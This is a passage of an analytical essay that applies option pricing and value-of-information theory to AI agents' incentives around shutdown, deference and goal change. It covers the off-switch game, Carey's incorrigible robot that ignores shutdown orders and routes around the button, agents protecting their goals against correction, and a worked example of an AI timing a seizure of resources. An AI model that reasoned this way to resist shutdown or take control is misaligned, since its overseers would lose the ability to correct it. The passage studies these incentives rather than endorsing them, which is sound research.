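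The effect of volatility is probably the part of option theory that carries over most clearly to agents, since it requires no market price and no trading. Suppose an agent expects to be shut down, which brings a reward of 0, and its goal gives no outcome a lower reward than that. A plan with a 1% chance of bringing 50 and a 99% chance of bringing 0 is worth 0.5 to the agent, so it will prefer the plan to waiting, however much damage a failure does to others. This floor comes from the agent's goal rather than from a law on limited liability, so the agent still has something to lose if its goal counts the damage or ranks some outcomes below shutdown.

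### Ruin

Suppose an agent values a resource linearly, so that 200 units are twice as good as 100. It starts with 100 units, and its holding then changes twice at random, each time equally likely to rise or fall. If the holding ever falls below 70, the agent loses everything.

| Path | Steps of 10 | Steps of 20 | Steps of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| Up, down | 100 | 100 | 100 |
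| Down, up | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Down, down | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **100** | **85** | **70** |

Without the threshold, all three averages would be 100. Volatility hurts this agent even though it is not risk-averse. Jensen's inequality doesn't apply, because the payoff drops abruptly at 70 and so is not convex. With steps of 40, the payoff also depends on the path: going up and then down ends at 100, while going down and then up ends in ruin. Risk aversion can separately cause an option's value to fall with volatility, as *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (Alexander and Chen, 2018) finds for real options whose risk-averse holder cannot hedge.

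In finance, a *knock-out* option has this feature. It is cancelled if the underlying touches a set barrier before expiry. Merton's 1973 paper prices the "down-and-out" version, which is cancelled when the price falls to the barrier. But a barrier alone does not reverse the effect of volatility. A call with a strike of 100 that is cancelled below 70 has expected payoffs of 5, 10 and 20 for the three step sizes above, the same as a call without the barrier, because the paths that hit the barrier all end at 100 or lower, where the call pays nothing anyway.

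What matters is how much the holder loses at the barrier. Let the price $S$ move continuously, ignore interest, and put the barrier $H$ at or above the strike $K$. A holder who could cash in for $H-K$ on reaching the barrier would have a fair game worth $S-K$. The knock-out takes that $H-K$ away, so the option is worth

$$(S-K)-(H-K)\,P(\text{the price hits } H).$$

If the strike is below the barrier, more volatility lowers the option's value by making the price more likely to hit the barrier. If the strike equals the barrier, volatility makes no difference, and if the strike is higher, more volatility raises the option's value. The agent's resource is the case $K=0$, so its whole value of 70 is lost at the barrier. Over one year in the Black–Scholes model with zero interest, the resource is worth almost exactly 100 at 10% volatility, 94 at 20% and 69 at 40%.

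An agent close to a threshold may therefore be either reckless or very careful, depending on how much it has to lose. Shareholders whose firm is about to default have almost nothing at stake, so they gain from a gamble. An agent that holds 75 and loses everything if it falls below 70 has all 75 at stake, so it should refuse the next step of 20 if it can.

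## Whether uncertainty about goals acts like volatility

Volatility makes a choice among futures more valuable only if the agent sees how things have turned out before it chooses. People use "goal uncertainty" for at least four different situations, and it acts like volatility in only one of them. The two are easy to confuse because POWER averages over many possible goals, much as an option's expected payoff averages over many possible prices.

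### Two projects and two goals

An agent can carry out project A or project B, but not both. It has one of two equally likely goals. Project A is worth 1 under goal A and 0 under goal B, and project B is the reverse. The agent can commit to a project today or wait until tomorrow to choose.

If the agent knows its goal and only an observer is unsure, the observer's average for the open position is 1, because the agent will pick the right project whichever goal it has. The observer's average for a position locked into project A is 1/2. But the agent itself gains nothing by staying open. If its goal is A, it can commit to project A today and get 1, which waiting can't improve on.

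Now suppose the agent, too, is unsure of its goals but is certain to learn them overnight. Committing today is worth 1/2 and waiting is worth 1, so the agent would give up as much as 1/2 to keep its options open.

If the agent will never learn more about its goal, it gets 1/2 on average whether it chooses today or tomorrow, so it gains nothing by waiting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows more generally that an agent in a Markov decision process that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if that function were the average of the candidates.

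Finally, the goal itself might change. The agent has goal A today, and with probability $p$ it will have goal B tomorrow. If it keeps its options open, then with probability $p$ it will choose project B, which is worth 0 by today's goal. Keeping its options open is therefore worth $1-p$ by today's goal, while committing to project A today is worth 1.

| Source of the uncertainty | Commit today | Stay open | Agent's gain from staying open |
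|---|---|---|---|
| Only an observer is unsure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent is unsure and will find out in time | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The agent is unsure and will never find out | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The goal may flip with probability $p$ | 1 | $1-p$ | $-p$ |

With $p=1/2$, the agent that learns its goal and the agent whose goal may flip each pick A half the time and B half the time, so someone who saw only tomorrow's choices could not tell them apart. Yet keeping both options open gains 1/2 for the agent that learns, because it judges tomorrow's choice by the goal it will have discovered, and loses 1/2 for the agent whose goal may flip, because it judges that choice by the goal it has now. Kreps's formula for menus values each future choice by the tastes the agent will have then, so it would count a flipped goal as a discovery.

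### How much of the doubt gets resolved

Only the agent that learns about its goal before it has to choose resembles the holder of an option, but it doesn't need to learn everything. If it gets a hint overnight that points to the right goal 80% of the time, following the hint is worth 0.8. Keeping its choices open then gains 0.3, instead of the 0.5 it would gain if it learned the goal for certain.

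The variance of a project's value splits accordingly. If $V$ is the value and $I$ is what the agent will have learned by the time it chooses, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(V)=\operatorname{Var}(E[V\mid I])+E[\operatorname{Var}(V\mid I)].$$

Project A is worth 1 or 0 with even odds, a variance of 0.25. After the hint, the agent's estimate of its value is either 0.8 or 0.2, which has a variance of 0.09. The other 0.16 is variance that remains when the agent chooses, and it adds nothing to the value of waiting. This split is rarely needed in option theory because the holder of a call can look up the share price on the last day, while nobody quotes a price for how well an outcome serves an agent's true goal.

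If the uncertainty about an agent's goals is the observer's and not the agent's, that weakens the inference from high POWER to a motive for keeping options open. Turner and colleagues mention that the distribution over reward functions may describe people's doubts about what a future system will optimize. Tarsney uses a randomly generated utility function to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals. In the example, the observer's averages of 1 and 1/2 are correct, but an agent that knows its goal has no such uncertainty to average over.

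Turner and colleagues add that their results do not require uncertainty about the goal, since they also hold for a single known reward function. That's true, but with a known goal the results are counts of how many permutations of its rewards would favor each action. Thorstad calls such counts motivationally inert, because an agent maximizes its own values, not a permuted copy of them. Thorstad's more charitable reading concerns nearby possible agents. An agent that wants to shut down could easily have ended up with other values, so people who train many similar agents should expect many to avoid shutdown. This is a forecast about a population of agents, and it depends on how training actually distributes goals.

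POWER is still informative about a closure that somebody else picks. If an outsider is about to lock the agent into project A, preventing it is worth up to 1 to an agent with goal B and nothing to an agent with goal A. The average is the observer's figure of 1/2. Shutdown is often a closure of this kind, so many agents might resist it even though none of them values open options as such. An irreversible move straight to the agent's favorite outcome would distinguish protecting a known goal from valuing open options. An agent that knows its goal would make the move at once, while an agent that still expected to learn something might hold back.

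### A known goal in an uncertain world

An agent that is sure of its goal can still be unsure how to achieve it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts an example from a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which requires fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 if the weather is fine and −5 if it rains, with even odds. Buying a ticket today is worth 2.5. Waiting until Sunday to decide is worth 5, so the photographer would pay up to 2.5 today for the chance to wait, even though the goal is fixed and certain.

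An agent that will learn its goal is in the photographer's position. Its fixed aim is to serve whichever goal turns out to be right, and the right goal is an unknown fact, like the weather.

I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, in a three-page note. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of a free observation. Then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{ij}\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

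This is the earlier inequality for choosing late, with each alternative's value replaced by an act's expected utility after the observation. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever is observed. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage published an independent proof in 1954.

Good's theorem also makes the comparison with volatility exact. The expected utility of the best act is a convex function of the agent's probabilities, and an observation is a mean-preserving spread of those probabilities. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) therefore uses Jensen's inequality to show that the value of information is non-negative.

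*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists the theorem's assumptions. The agent must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Learning must also not change its available acts or its utility function, which rules out the agent whose goal may flip. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may reasonably refuse free information, because it might be misleading. Correct updating is also demanding, because the exact calculation is intractable in general and a real machine would have to approximate it.

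The agent must also be able to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies agents that have a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judge a plan by its lowest expected value over that range. Free information can lower the value of such an agent's best plan if the agent has to act on the information, but not if the available plans include ignoring it.

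### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same reasoning to ask when a robot would leave its off switch working. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human and has a plan worth $U$ to her, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for 0, or propose the plan and wait. The human knows $U$, and if she is rational she allows the plan when $U\ge 0$ and presses the switch otherwise. Compared with the better of the robot's two other choices, waiting gains

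$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0).$$

This is flexibility value again, and its first term is the expected payoff of a call with a strike of zero. The flexibility value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Oddly, the human exercises this option, while the robot counts the payoff as its own.

Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's coauthors. A software assistant might book an expensive hotel for Alice. By the assistant's estimate, the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. When the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking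 is worth 40.5. The spread is the same in both versions, but in the second Alice would refuse only 10% of the time, so her answer would rarely change the outcome.

For normally distributed beliefs, the incentive to wait, $\Delta$, rises with the standard deviation and falls as the mean moves away from zero. At a mean of 10, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 20 raises $\Delta$ from 0.83 to 3.96. The robot's uncertainty acts like volatility, provided that the human's decision resolves it. If lightning rather than the human might switch the robot off, waiting yields $U$ or 0 at random, which on average is no better than the best choice between acting and switching off. A robot already sure of $U$ also gains nothing by waiting, and is willing to wait only if the human never makes a mistake.

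Real people do make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human allow the plan with a probability $\pi(U)$, and show that when the robot's belief is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human is more likely to approve better plans. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Their example of a case in which the second term wins is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it.

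A robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants is less useful to the human, so making it as doubtful as possible is not a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to and then decide. The option value comes from the information, whether or not a human with a switch provides it.

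### When an unsure agent still does not defer

Neth's main objection depends on the difference between learning Alice's answer and letting her decide. The assistant in the earlier example puts the hotel's value between −10 and 90. If there is a small probability $\varepsilon$ that the answer it hears doesn't reflect what Alice wants, because she is lying or fooling herself or it mishears her, then deferring is worth $40.5-41\varepsilon$. That is less than the 40 from booking outright once $\varepsilon$ passes about 1.2%. The assistant would still be willing to hear her answer, as Good's theorem requires, but it would book the hotel even if she said no.

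The 1.2% depends heavily on how confident the assistant was initially. By the same arithmetic, the assistant that thought the booking was worth between −40 and 60 would keep deferring until Alice's answers were wrong about 31% of the time. Whether a machine defers may therefore depend on a prior that is as hard for its designers to get right as a reward function.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot pursues a human's goals while learning what they are. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and computes the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$.

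The faulty robot is still unsure about $\theta$, but it considers the risky action better whatever $\theta$ is. Nothing the human could tell it about $\theta$ would change its choice, so it calculates that her instructions are worthless, including an instruction to shut down. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays. The earlier theorems don't cover this robot because they assume that its beliefs about the human are correct.

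*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) describes a similar failure, in which a robot disobeys even its first order if none of the preferences it considers possible would make that order the best one.

Carey shows that wiring the robot to obey shutdown orders helps. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores her, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot may find a route around the place where the button works. One remedy is to compensate the robot for being shut down by giving it the reward it would have expected from carrying on, which amounts to buying back its future at the robot's own valuation. This works in one version of Carey's game, where the robot loses a little by avoiding the button. In another version the robot gains a little by avoiding it, and the human again loses on average.

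Later work questions the assumption that the human is the better-informed party. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a human who wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems she has. Her AI assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Human's system | Older code | Newer code |
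|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They get an average of 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The best joint plan therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking her, even though both want the same thing and she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if she knows everything it knows. If she knows only part of it, though, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less.

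Doubt about the human's goals is therefore not enough on its own. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that this doubt is necessary if the human is imperfectly rational. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that would be enough for a value-learning agent to shut down when it is certain that a vigilant human would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the human never requests an unneeded shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

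### Protecting the present goal

The robot in the off-switch game treats a correction as evidence about what it wanted all along, whereas an agent with a settled goal would treat it as a threat to that goal. In Tarsney's version of the usual illustration, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will by default try to prevent a change to wanting as few as possible, because the change would probably result in fewer paperclips. In the two-project example, such an agent would give up as much as $p$ either to commit today or to keep its choice open with a guarantee that its goal won't flip.

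Protecting a goal can conflict with keeping options open, although both appear on lists of convergent instrumental goals. An agent that expects its goal to change soon has a reason to use up its options first. Suppose the paperclip maker has two projects, one of which will produce paperclips while the other will produce none. Each is equally likely to be the productive one, and the agent will learn tomorrow which it is. Overnight, with probability $p$, somebody turns it into an agent that wants no paperclips and would pick the useless project. By its current goal, committing today is worth 1/2 and waiting is worth $1-p$, so it should wait if $p$ is below 1/2 and commit if $p$ is above 1/2.

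Agents need not always protect their goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a superior intelligence that can read a paperclip maker's code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead of paperclips. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the paperclip maker rewrites its own goal.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation at all, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so never fails to take the means to a goal it has. That may be right about what rationality forbids, but it doesn't change the $-p$ in the table, because an agent that ranks today's actions by today's goal counts the loss before it happens.

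Much then depends on which kind of agent people build. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems have settled goals by default, though it acknowledges rival conjectures. If it is correct, an AI system would value open options mainly because it is unsure about the world. Designers who wanted it to welcome correction would have to build in doubt about its goal and make sure that asking people was the best way to resolve that doubt.

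## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

An agent that expects to learn something useful can gain by delaying a step it cannot undo, even if the step already looks worthwhile. Economists have studied this gain since the 1970s, first in decisions about forests and rivers and later in decisions about factories.

### From forests to factories

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in two papers of the same year, asked how a cost-benefit analysis should treat irreversible development. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains their idea with a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but nobody knows yet what the forest's ecology and genetic material are worth. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving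 it later, while preserving it now leaves both choices open. An analysis that compares only "clear now" with "preserve forever" misses this difference. *Quasi-option value* is the gain from delaying an irreversible step when more information will arrive.

The same structure appeared in finance a little later. Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in 1977, in a paper on corporate borrowing that treated a firm's opportunities for growth as call options. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, wrote that such opportunities account for a substantial part of most firms' market value. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in a journal in 1986), McDonald and Siegel derived a formula for the best time to invest. Their opening example, a canal through Everglades National Park, was again environmental. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment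 under Uncertainty* brought the subject to a wide audience.

### Now or next year

A project costs 100, and next year the firm will learn whether it is worth 160 or 60, which are equally likely. Interest is zero, and the project would earn nothing in the meantime. Investing today brings 110 on average, a gain of 10. If the firm waits, it will invest only in the good case, so it gains 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Waiting is better by 20, although investing today is profitable and would be the right choice if the firm could not wait.

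That 20 is half of the 40 the firm would lose in the bad case. If the good outcome rises from 160 to 200, investing today is worth 30 and waiting is worth 50, so the gap is still 20. If instead the bad outcome falls from 60 to 40, the gap grows to 30. For a project with value $V$ and cost $I$,

$$E[\max(V-I,\,0)]-(E[V]-I)=E[\max(I-V,\,0)].$$

The right side is the expected payoff of a put, which is again the value of the right to back out, and only bad outcomes contribute to that value.

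Ben Bernanke formulated this as the "bad news principle" in 1983. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), an earlier version of the 1983 paper, states the accompanying rule that a firm should invest now only if delay would cost more than the probability that investing will be a mistake multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the example, that product is $\tfrac12\times40=20$.

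A project's expected profit is a poor guide to when to invest. Suppose investing costs 100 and waiting to learn the project's value costs 5. If the project is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or 60, investing today gains 430 on average. The firm should wait, because it can then invest only if the value is 1,000, which raises the average gain to 445. If the project is sure to be worth 101, the firm should invest immediately, because waiting would cost 5 and reveal nothing new.

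Bernanke used the principle to explain slumps. When energy exporters form a cartel that may not last, firms in importing countries don't know whether to buy energy-saving or energy-intensive equipment. Investment can collapse until the cartel's future becomes clearer, even though either purchase might look better than holding cash.

*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extends the principle to profits that move up or down over many periods. Possible good news doesn't affect when a firm should enter, because a firm that enters now and one that waits collect the same profits once the good news arrives. A regulation that cuts only very high profits therefore makes the project less valuable without changing when the firm should enter.

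Waiting before an irreversible step can be the wrong choice for an agent if delay shrinks the good outcome. Suppose a project costs 100 and has two equally likely outcomes, and waiting one step reveals which will occur. The agent discounts by 0.9 per step and receives the project's value as a single reward when it acts. If the outcomes are 160 and 60, waiting is worth 27 and acting now is worth 10. If they are 500 and 60, waiting and acting now are both worth 180, and if the good outcome is any larger, the agent should act now. An agent that expects one big payoff may therefore be less patient than a firm that expects a stream of income.

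Waiting before an irreversible investment can be worthwhile even after discounting future income and hedging the risk. Pindyck describes a factory that costs 800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for 100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to 150 or 50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today is worth 300 and waiting a year is worth 386. The firm could remove its risk by selling widgets on a futures market, but building today would still be worth only 300, so it should still wait. Waiting lets the firm avoid building if the price falls, which is valuable even to a firm that doesn't mind risk.

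### How far above cost the value must rise

News usually arrives gradually. McDonald and Siegel let the project's value $V$ fluctuate continuously, like the stock in the Black–Scholes model, and give the firm unlimited time to invest. The firm picks a threshold $C$ and pays the cost $I$ when $V$ first reaches it. A higher threshold means a larger gain, $C-I$, but the firm gets it later and perhaps never. A unit of money to be paid when $V$ first reaches $C$ is worth $(V/C)^\beta$ today, so the right to invest is worth

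$$F(V)=(C-I)\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^{\beta}.$$

To find $\beta$, note that the right pays nothing while the firm waits, so its value must grow at the interest rate $r$ on average. Let $\sigma$ be the volatility and $\delta$ the payout rate, meaning the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that the firm misses by waiting. The rules for continuous random movements give $V^\beta$ an expected growth rate of $\tfrac12\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)+(r-\delta)\beta$. Setting this equal to $r$ gives

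$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)+(r-\delta)\beta-r=0,$$

and $\beta$ is the positive root, which is greater than 1 whenever $\delta$ is positive. The best threshold maximizes $F$. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to $C$ to zero gives $1/(C-I)=\beta/C$, and so

$$C^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I.$$

With interest and payout rates of 4% and volatility of 20%, the equation reduces to $0.02\,\beta(\beta-1)=0.04$, so $\beta=2$ and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, investing now would gain nothing, but the right to invest later is worth $100\times(\tfrac12)^2=25$. If the project's value has no expected growth, it has only an even chance of ever reaching 200, so a firm that waits may never invest.

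| Volatility | β | Invest when value reaches | Value of the right when the project is worth its cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 × cost | 13 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 × cost | 25 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 × cost | 36 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 × cost | 45 |

More uncertainty makes the right to invest more valuable and the firm slower to use it. Pindyck sees this in how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for land that might contain oil but spent less on developing it.

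The rule survives without a market in which to trade the project's risk. Pindyck derives an equation of the same form for a firm that simply maximizes expected discounted profit, with the firm's own discount rate in place of the interest rate. Finance theory then can't tell the firm which discount rate is correct, but an agent of the kind described earlier comes with one. Grasselli (2011), in *Getting Real with Real Options*, calculates the value of an investment opportunity when none of its risk can be hedged, and finds that waiting still adds value. The main source of that value, Grasselli concludes, is "time flexibility itself, more than the possibility of replication". (Risk aversion reduces it.)

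An agent that receives reward at every step needs the rule stated for a flow of reward. van den Goorbergh, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *Risk Aversion, Price Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments*, consider an investor who borrows the cost of an investment and then receives a fluctuating income from it forever. If the interest rate is 5% and the income has 10% volatility and no expected growth, a risk-neutral investor should wait until the income is about 1.37 times the interest on the loan.

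An agent's impatience can have the opposite effect to a rise in interest rates. If the interest rate in the base case doubles to 8% while the payout rate stays at 4%, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.78 times the cost, because delaying the payment saves more. But that calculation lets the project's expected growth rise with the interest rate. McDonald and Siegel hold growth fixed, which suits an agent better because impatience doesn't make the project grow faster. With no expected growth and a discount rate of 8%, the threshold falls to 1.64 times the cost.

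### Two measures of the same delay

Environmental economists and finance theorists measure the option value of waiting differently. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines both measures. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who is going to wait anyway. In the first example, waiting is worth 30 with learning and 10 without it, so the quasi-option value is 20. The *Dixit–Pindyck option value* is the value added by being free to act now or later, with learning, rather than having to choose between now and never. That is also $30-10=20$, but here the 10 is the gain from investing today.

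The two agree because delay costs nothing in the example. Now let the project earn some income this year, which the firm loses if it waits:

| Income lost by waiting | Invest now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 25 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

A positive quasi-option value is not a sufficient reason to wait. When waiting would lose 25, the firm should invest today, even though the quasi-option value is still 20. Traeger shows that the firm must add the quasi-option value to the value of being able to invest later without learning anything, here 10, and invest now only if doing so gains more than the sum, 30. The Dixit–Pindyck value is simpler to use, because the firm should wait whenever it is positive. When it is zero, the firm should invest now if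 that is profitable and otherwise needn't invest at all.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished the concept of option value in environmental economics from Bernanke's. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the environmental concept relates to Dixit and Pindyck's, and a version of the paper published in 2000 argued that the two were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that they generally are not, and Fisher conceded the point.

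*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) expresses both concepts in terms of traded options. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the time value of an American call. Quasi-option value is the price of a less familiar contract, worth the lesser of a European call and a European put. The paper therefore concludes that quasi-option value has little practical use. That is fair for deciding when to act, but quasi-option value does isolate how much of an agent's reason for waiting comes from learning.

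Estimates of the value of waiting vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

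### What has to be true of the agent's step

The case for waiting depends on how much of a mistake the agent could undo. If the firm in the first example could recover 90 of its 100 after a bad outcome, investing today would be worth 25, and waiting would be worth only 5 more. Pindyck notes that a steel plant has little use except making steel, and that even new office equipment resells for well below its purchase price. The moves in the two-room example are completely irreversible by assumption, but many of an agent's real steps will be only partly irreversible, like buying office equipment.

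Stopping can be as hard to reverse as starting. Pindyck describes a model of Dixit's in which a firm pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it. Uncertainty makes the firm slower to do either, and it may keep running at a loss in case prices recover. Many copper mines that opened when prices were high in the 1970s stayed open when prices were very low in the mid-1980s. An agent that nobody could restart might have a similar reason to put off shutting itself down, but only if it expected to learn something that could make it glad to have continued. Thorstad's agent, which knows that it prefers shutdown, has no such reason.

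As with doubt about goals, the information also has to arrive in time and be good enough to change the decision. In the first example, a hint that is right only 60% of the time has no value, because even after bad news the project's expected value is 100, which just covers its cost.

Experience also weakens the case for waiting. Bernanke pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white ones is the estimated chance of a good result. The investor adds a white marble after each good result and a black one after each bad result. With one marble of each color, the next result moves the estimate from 50% to either 67% or 33%. With fifty of each, it moves the estimate by about half a percentage point. The investor with the fuller urn is more willing to commit, because the next result will change the estimate less. By the same reasoning, an agent in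 a stable world should become less hesitant as it gains experience, even if it never becomes certain.

Finally, the opportunity has to last, and deadlines, accidents and rivals can all remove it. If the project has more than a two-in-three chance of disappearing before next year, the firm should invest today, since waiting would be worth less than 10.

### When acting is the way to learn

In the examples so far, the news arrives whether or not anyone invests. If the agent learns only by acting, the advice can reverse.

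In a variant of the first example, the firm learns nothing by waiting. It can instead spend 20 of the 100 on a first stage that reveals the project's value, then decide whether to spend the other 80. If the project is worth 160, the firm finishes it and gains 60. If it is worth 60, the firm stops and loses 20. Starting is therefore worth 20 on average, compared with 10 for committing to the whole project in advance.

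Starting can even be right when the full project is expected to lose money. With a good outcome of 130 instead of 160, the full project loses 5 on average, but starting it and keeping the right to stop gains 5. Pindyck credits the general result to a 1981 model by Roberts and Weitzman, in which each stage of a project reduces uncertainty about its final value, as drug trials and aircraft prototypes do. In that model, the project's value doesn't change over time, so a firm gains nothing by waiting.

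An agent may often be unable to learn what its own actions would do just by watching the world. In that case, option theory favors small experiments over waiting. But the first experiment must leave the agent able to stop, because if the agent can learn the result only by taking an irreversible step, it learns too late to change course.

### Waiting is not the same as gaining power

Waiting and gaining power are distinct motives, though both can keep futures open. Waiting leaves the agent's alternatives as they are, while gaining power usually requires it to act, and the action may close off other alternatives.

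In Pindyck's account of oil production, a company has to acquire reserves before it can drill wells. Buying reserves gives it the option to drill, but the purchase is itself an irreversible investment with its own price threshold. If the oil price is below that threshold, the company should wait to buy the reserves, even though they would add to what it can do later.

Suppose people cooperate with an AI system, and continued cooperation is worth 100 by the system's own goal. It could instead try to seize control of the resources it needs. The attempt has an even chance of success, is worth 160 if it succeeds and 60 if it fails, and ends the cooperation either way. The arithmetic is the same as for the first project, with cooperation in place of the cost. If the system had to choose now or never, it would make the attempt, for an average gain of 10. If it will learn in time whether the attempt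 would succeed, waiting raises the average gain to 30. Option value gives this system a reason to delay seizing power but not to give up on it, since it would act as soon as it learned that it would succeed.

Turner's result about guaranteed access to later states supports the same distinction, because it implies that taking control today instead of tomorrow can raise an agent's POWER only if the agent discounts later rewards or might lose the chance to take control by waiting.

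Sometimes, though, doing nothing is the irreversible choice. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, delay avoids unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming. Likewise, an agent may expect to learn tomorrow which of two projects is better. If people are about to lock it into one of them tonight, it has a reason to act now.

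## When to use an option, and how its value decays toward expiry

Waiting is only worthwhile if the holder eventually acts, so the holder must decide when to stop waiting. For a call on an asset that pays nothing out, exercising early is never better than waiting until expiry. Merton proved this in 1973 without relying on a forecast of the asset's price.

### Why a call can wait until the last day

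Suppose the asset under the 100-strike call has risen to 130 with six months to go, and interest is 5%. Exercising now brings 30. The call must be worth more than that, because 100 due in six months costs only 97.53 today. If somebody offered the call for 31, a trader could borrow a unit of the asset, sell it for 130, buy the call, lend out 97.53 and have 1.47 left over. At expiry the loan returns 100, enough to exercise the call and give the asset back. If the asset has dropped below 100, the trader buys it at the lower price and keeps the difference. The trader can't lose, so the call must cost at least 32.47. In general, as long as interest is positive and time remains,

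$$C \;\ge\; S-Ke^{-rT} \;>\; S-K.$$

A holder who no longer wants the call should therefore sell it instead of exercising it, even if the asset's price is about to fall. Cox and Rubinstein (1985), in *Options Markets*, compare the holder to someone who can't drive a car until they make a payment they owe on it. That person has no reason to pay early if the car would stay in the garage anyway.

An agent usually can't sell its option, but part of the argument survives without a market. If the holder means to keep the asset until expiry, exercising early gets it the same asset, costs it the interest on the strike and takes away its right to back out. That comparison uses no prices or probabilities. A holder who wants to exercise early and sell the asset before it falls is a different matter, since the advice to that holder was to sell the call. (A risk-averse holder who can't sell may also exercise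 early.)

The condition that the asset pays nothing out is harder for an agent to meet. It holds in Tarsney's decision trees, but in a Markov decision process, an agent that waits misses the reward it could collect in a better state.

### What payouts change

Exercising a call just before a dividend gains the dividend but gives up the interest on the strike and the right to back out. With a month to go and 5% interest, the interest on a strike of 100 is about 0.42, so a final dividend of 0.30 is never a reason to exercise. A dividend of 5 is a reason if the asset's price is so far above 100 that the right to back out has almost no value. Cox and Rubinstein give the extreme case of a firm that pays out all its assets as one dividend. The stock is worthless afterwards, so anyone whose call has any exercise value should exercise it before the dividend.

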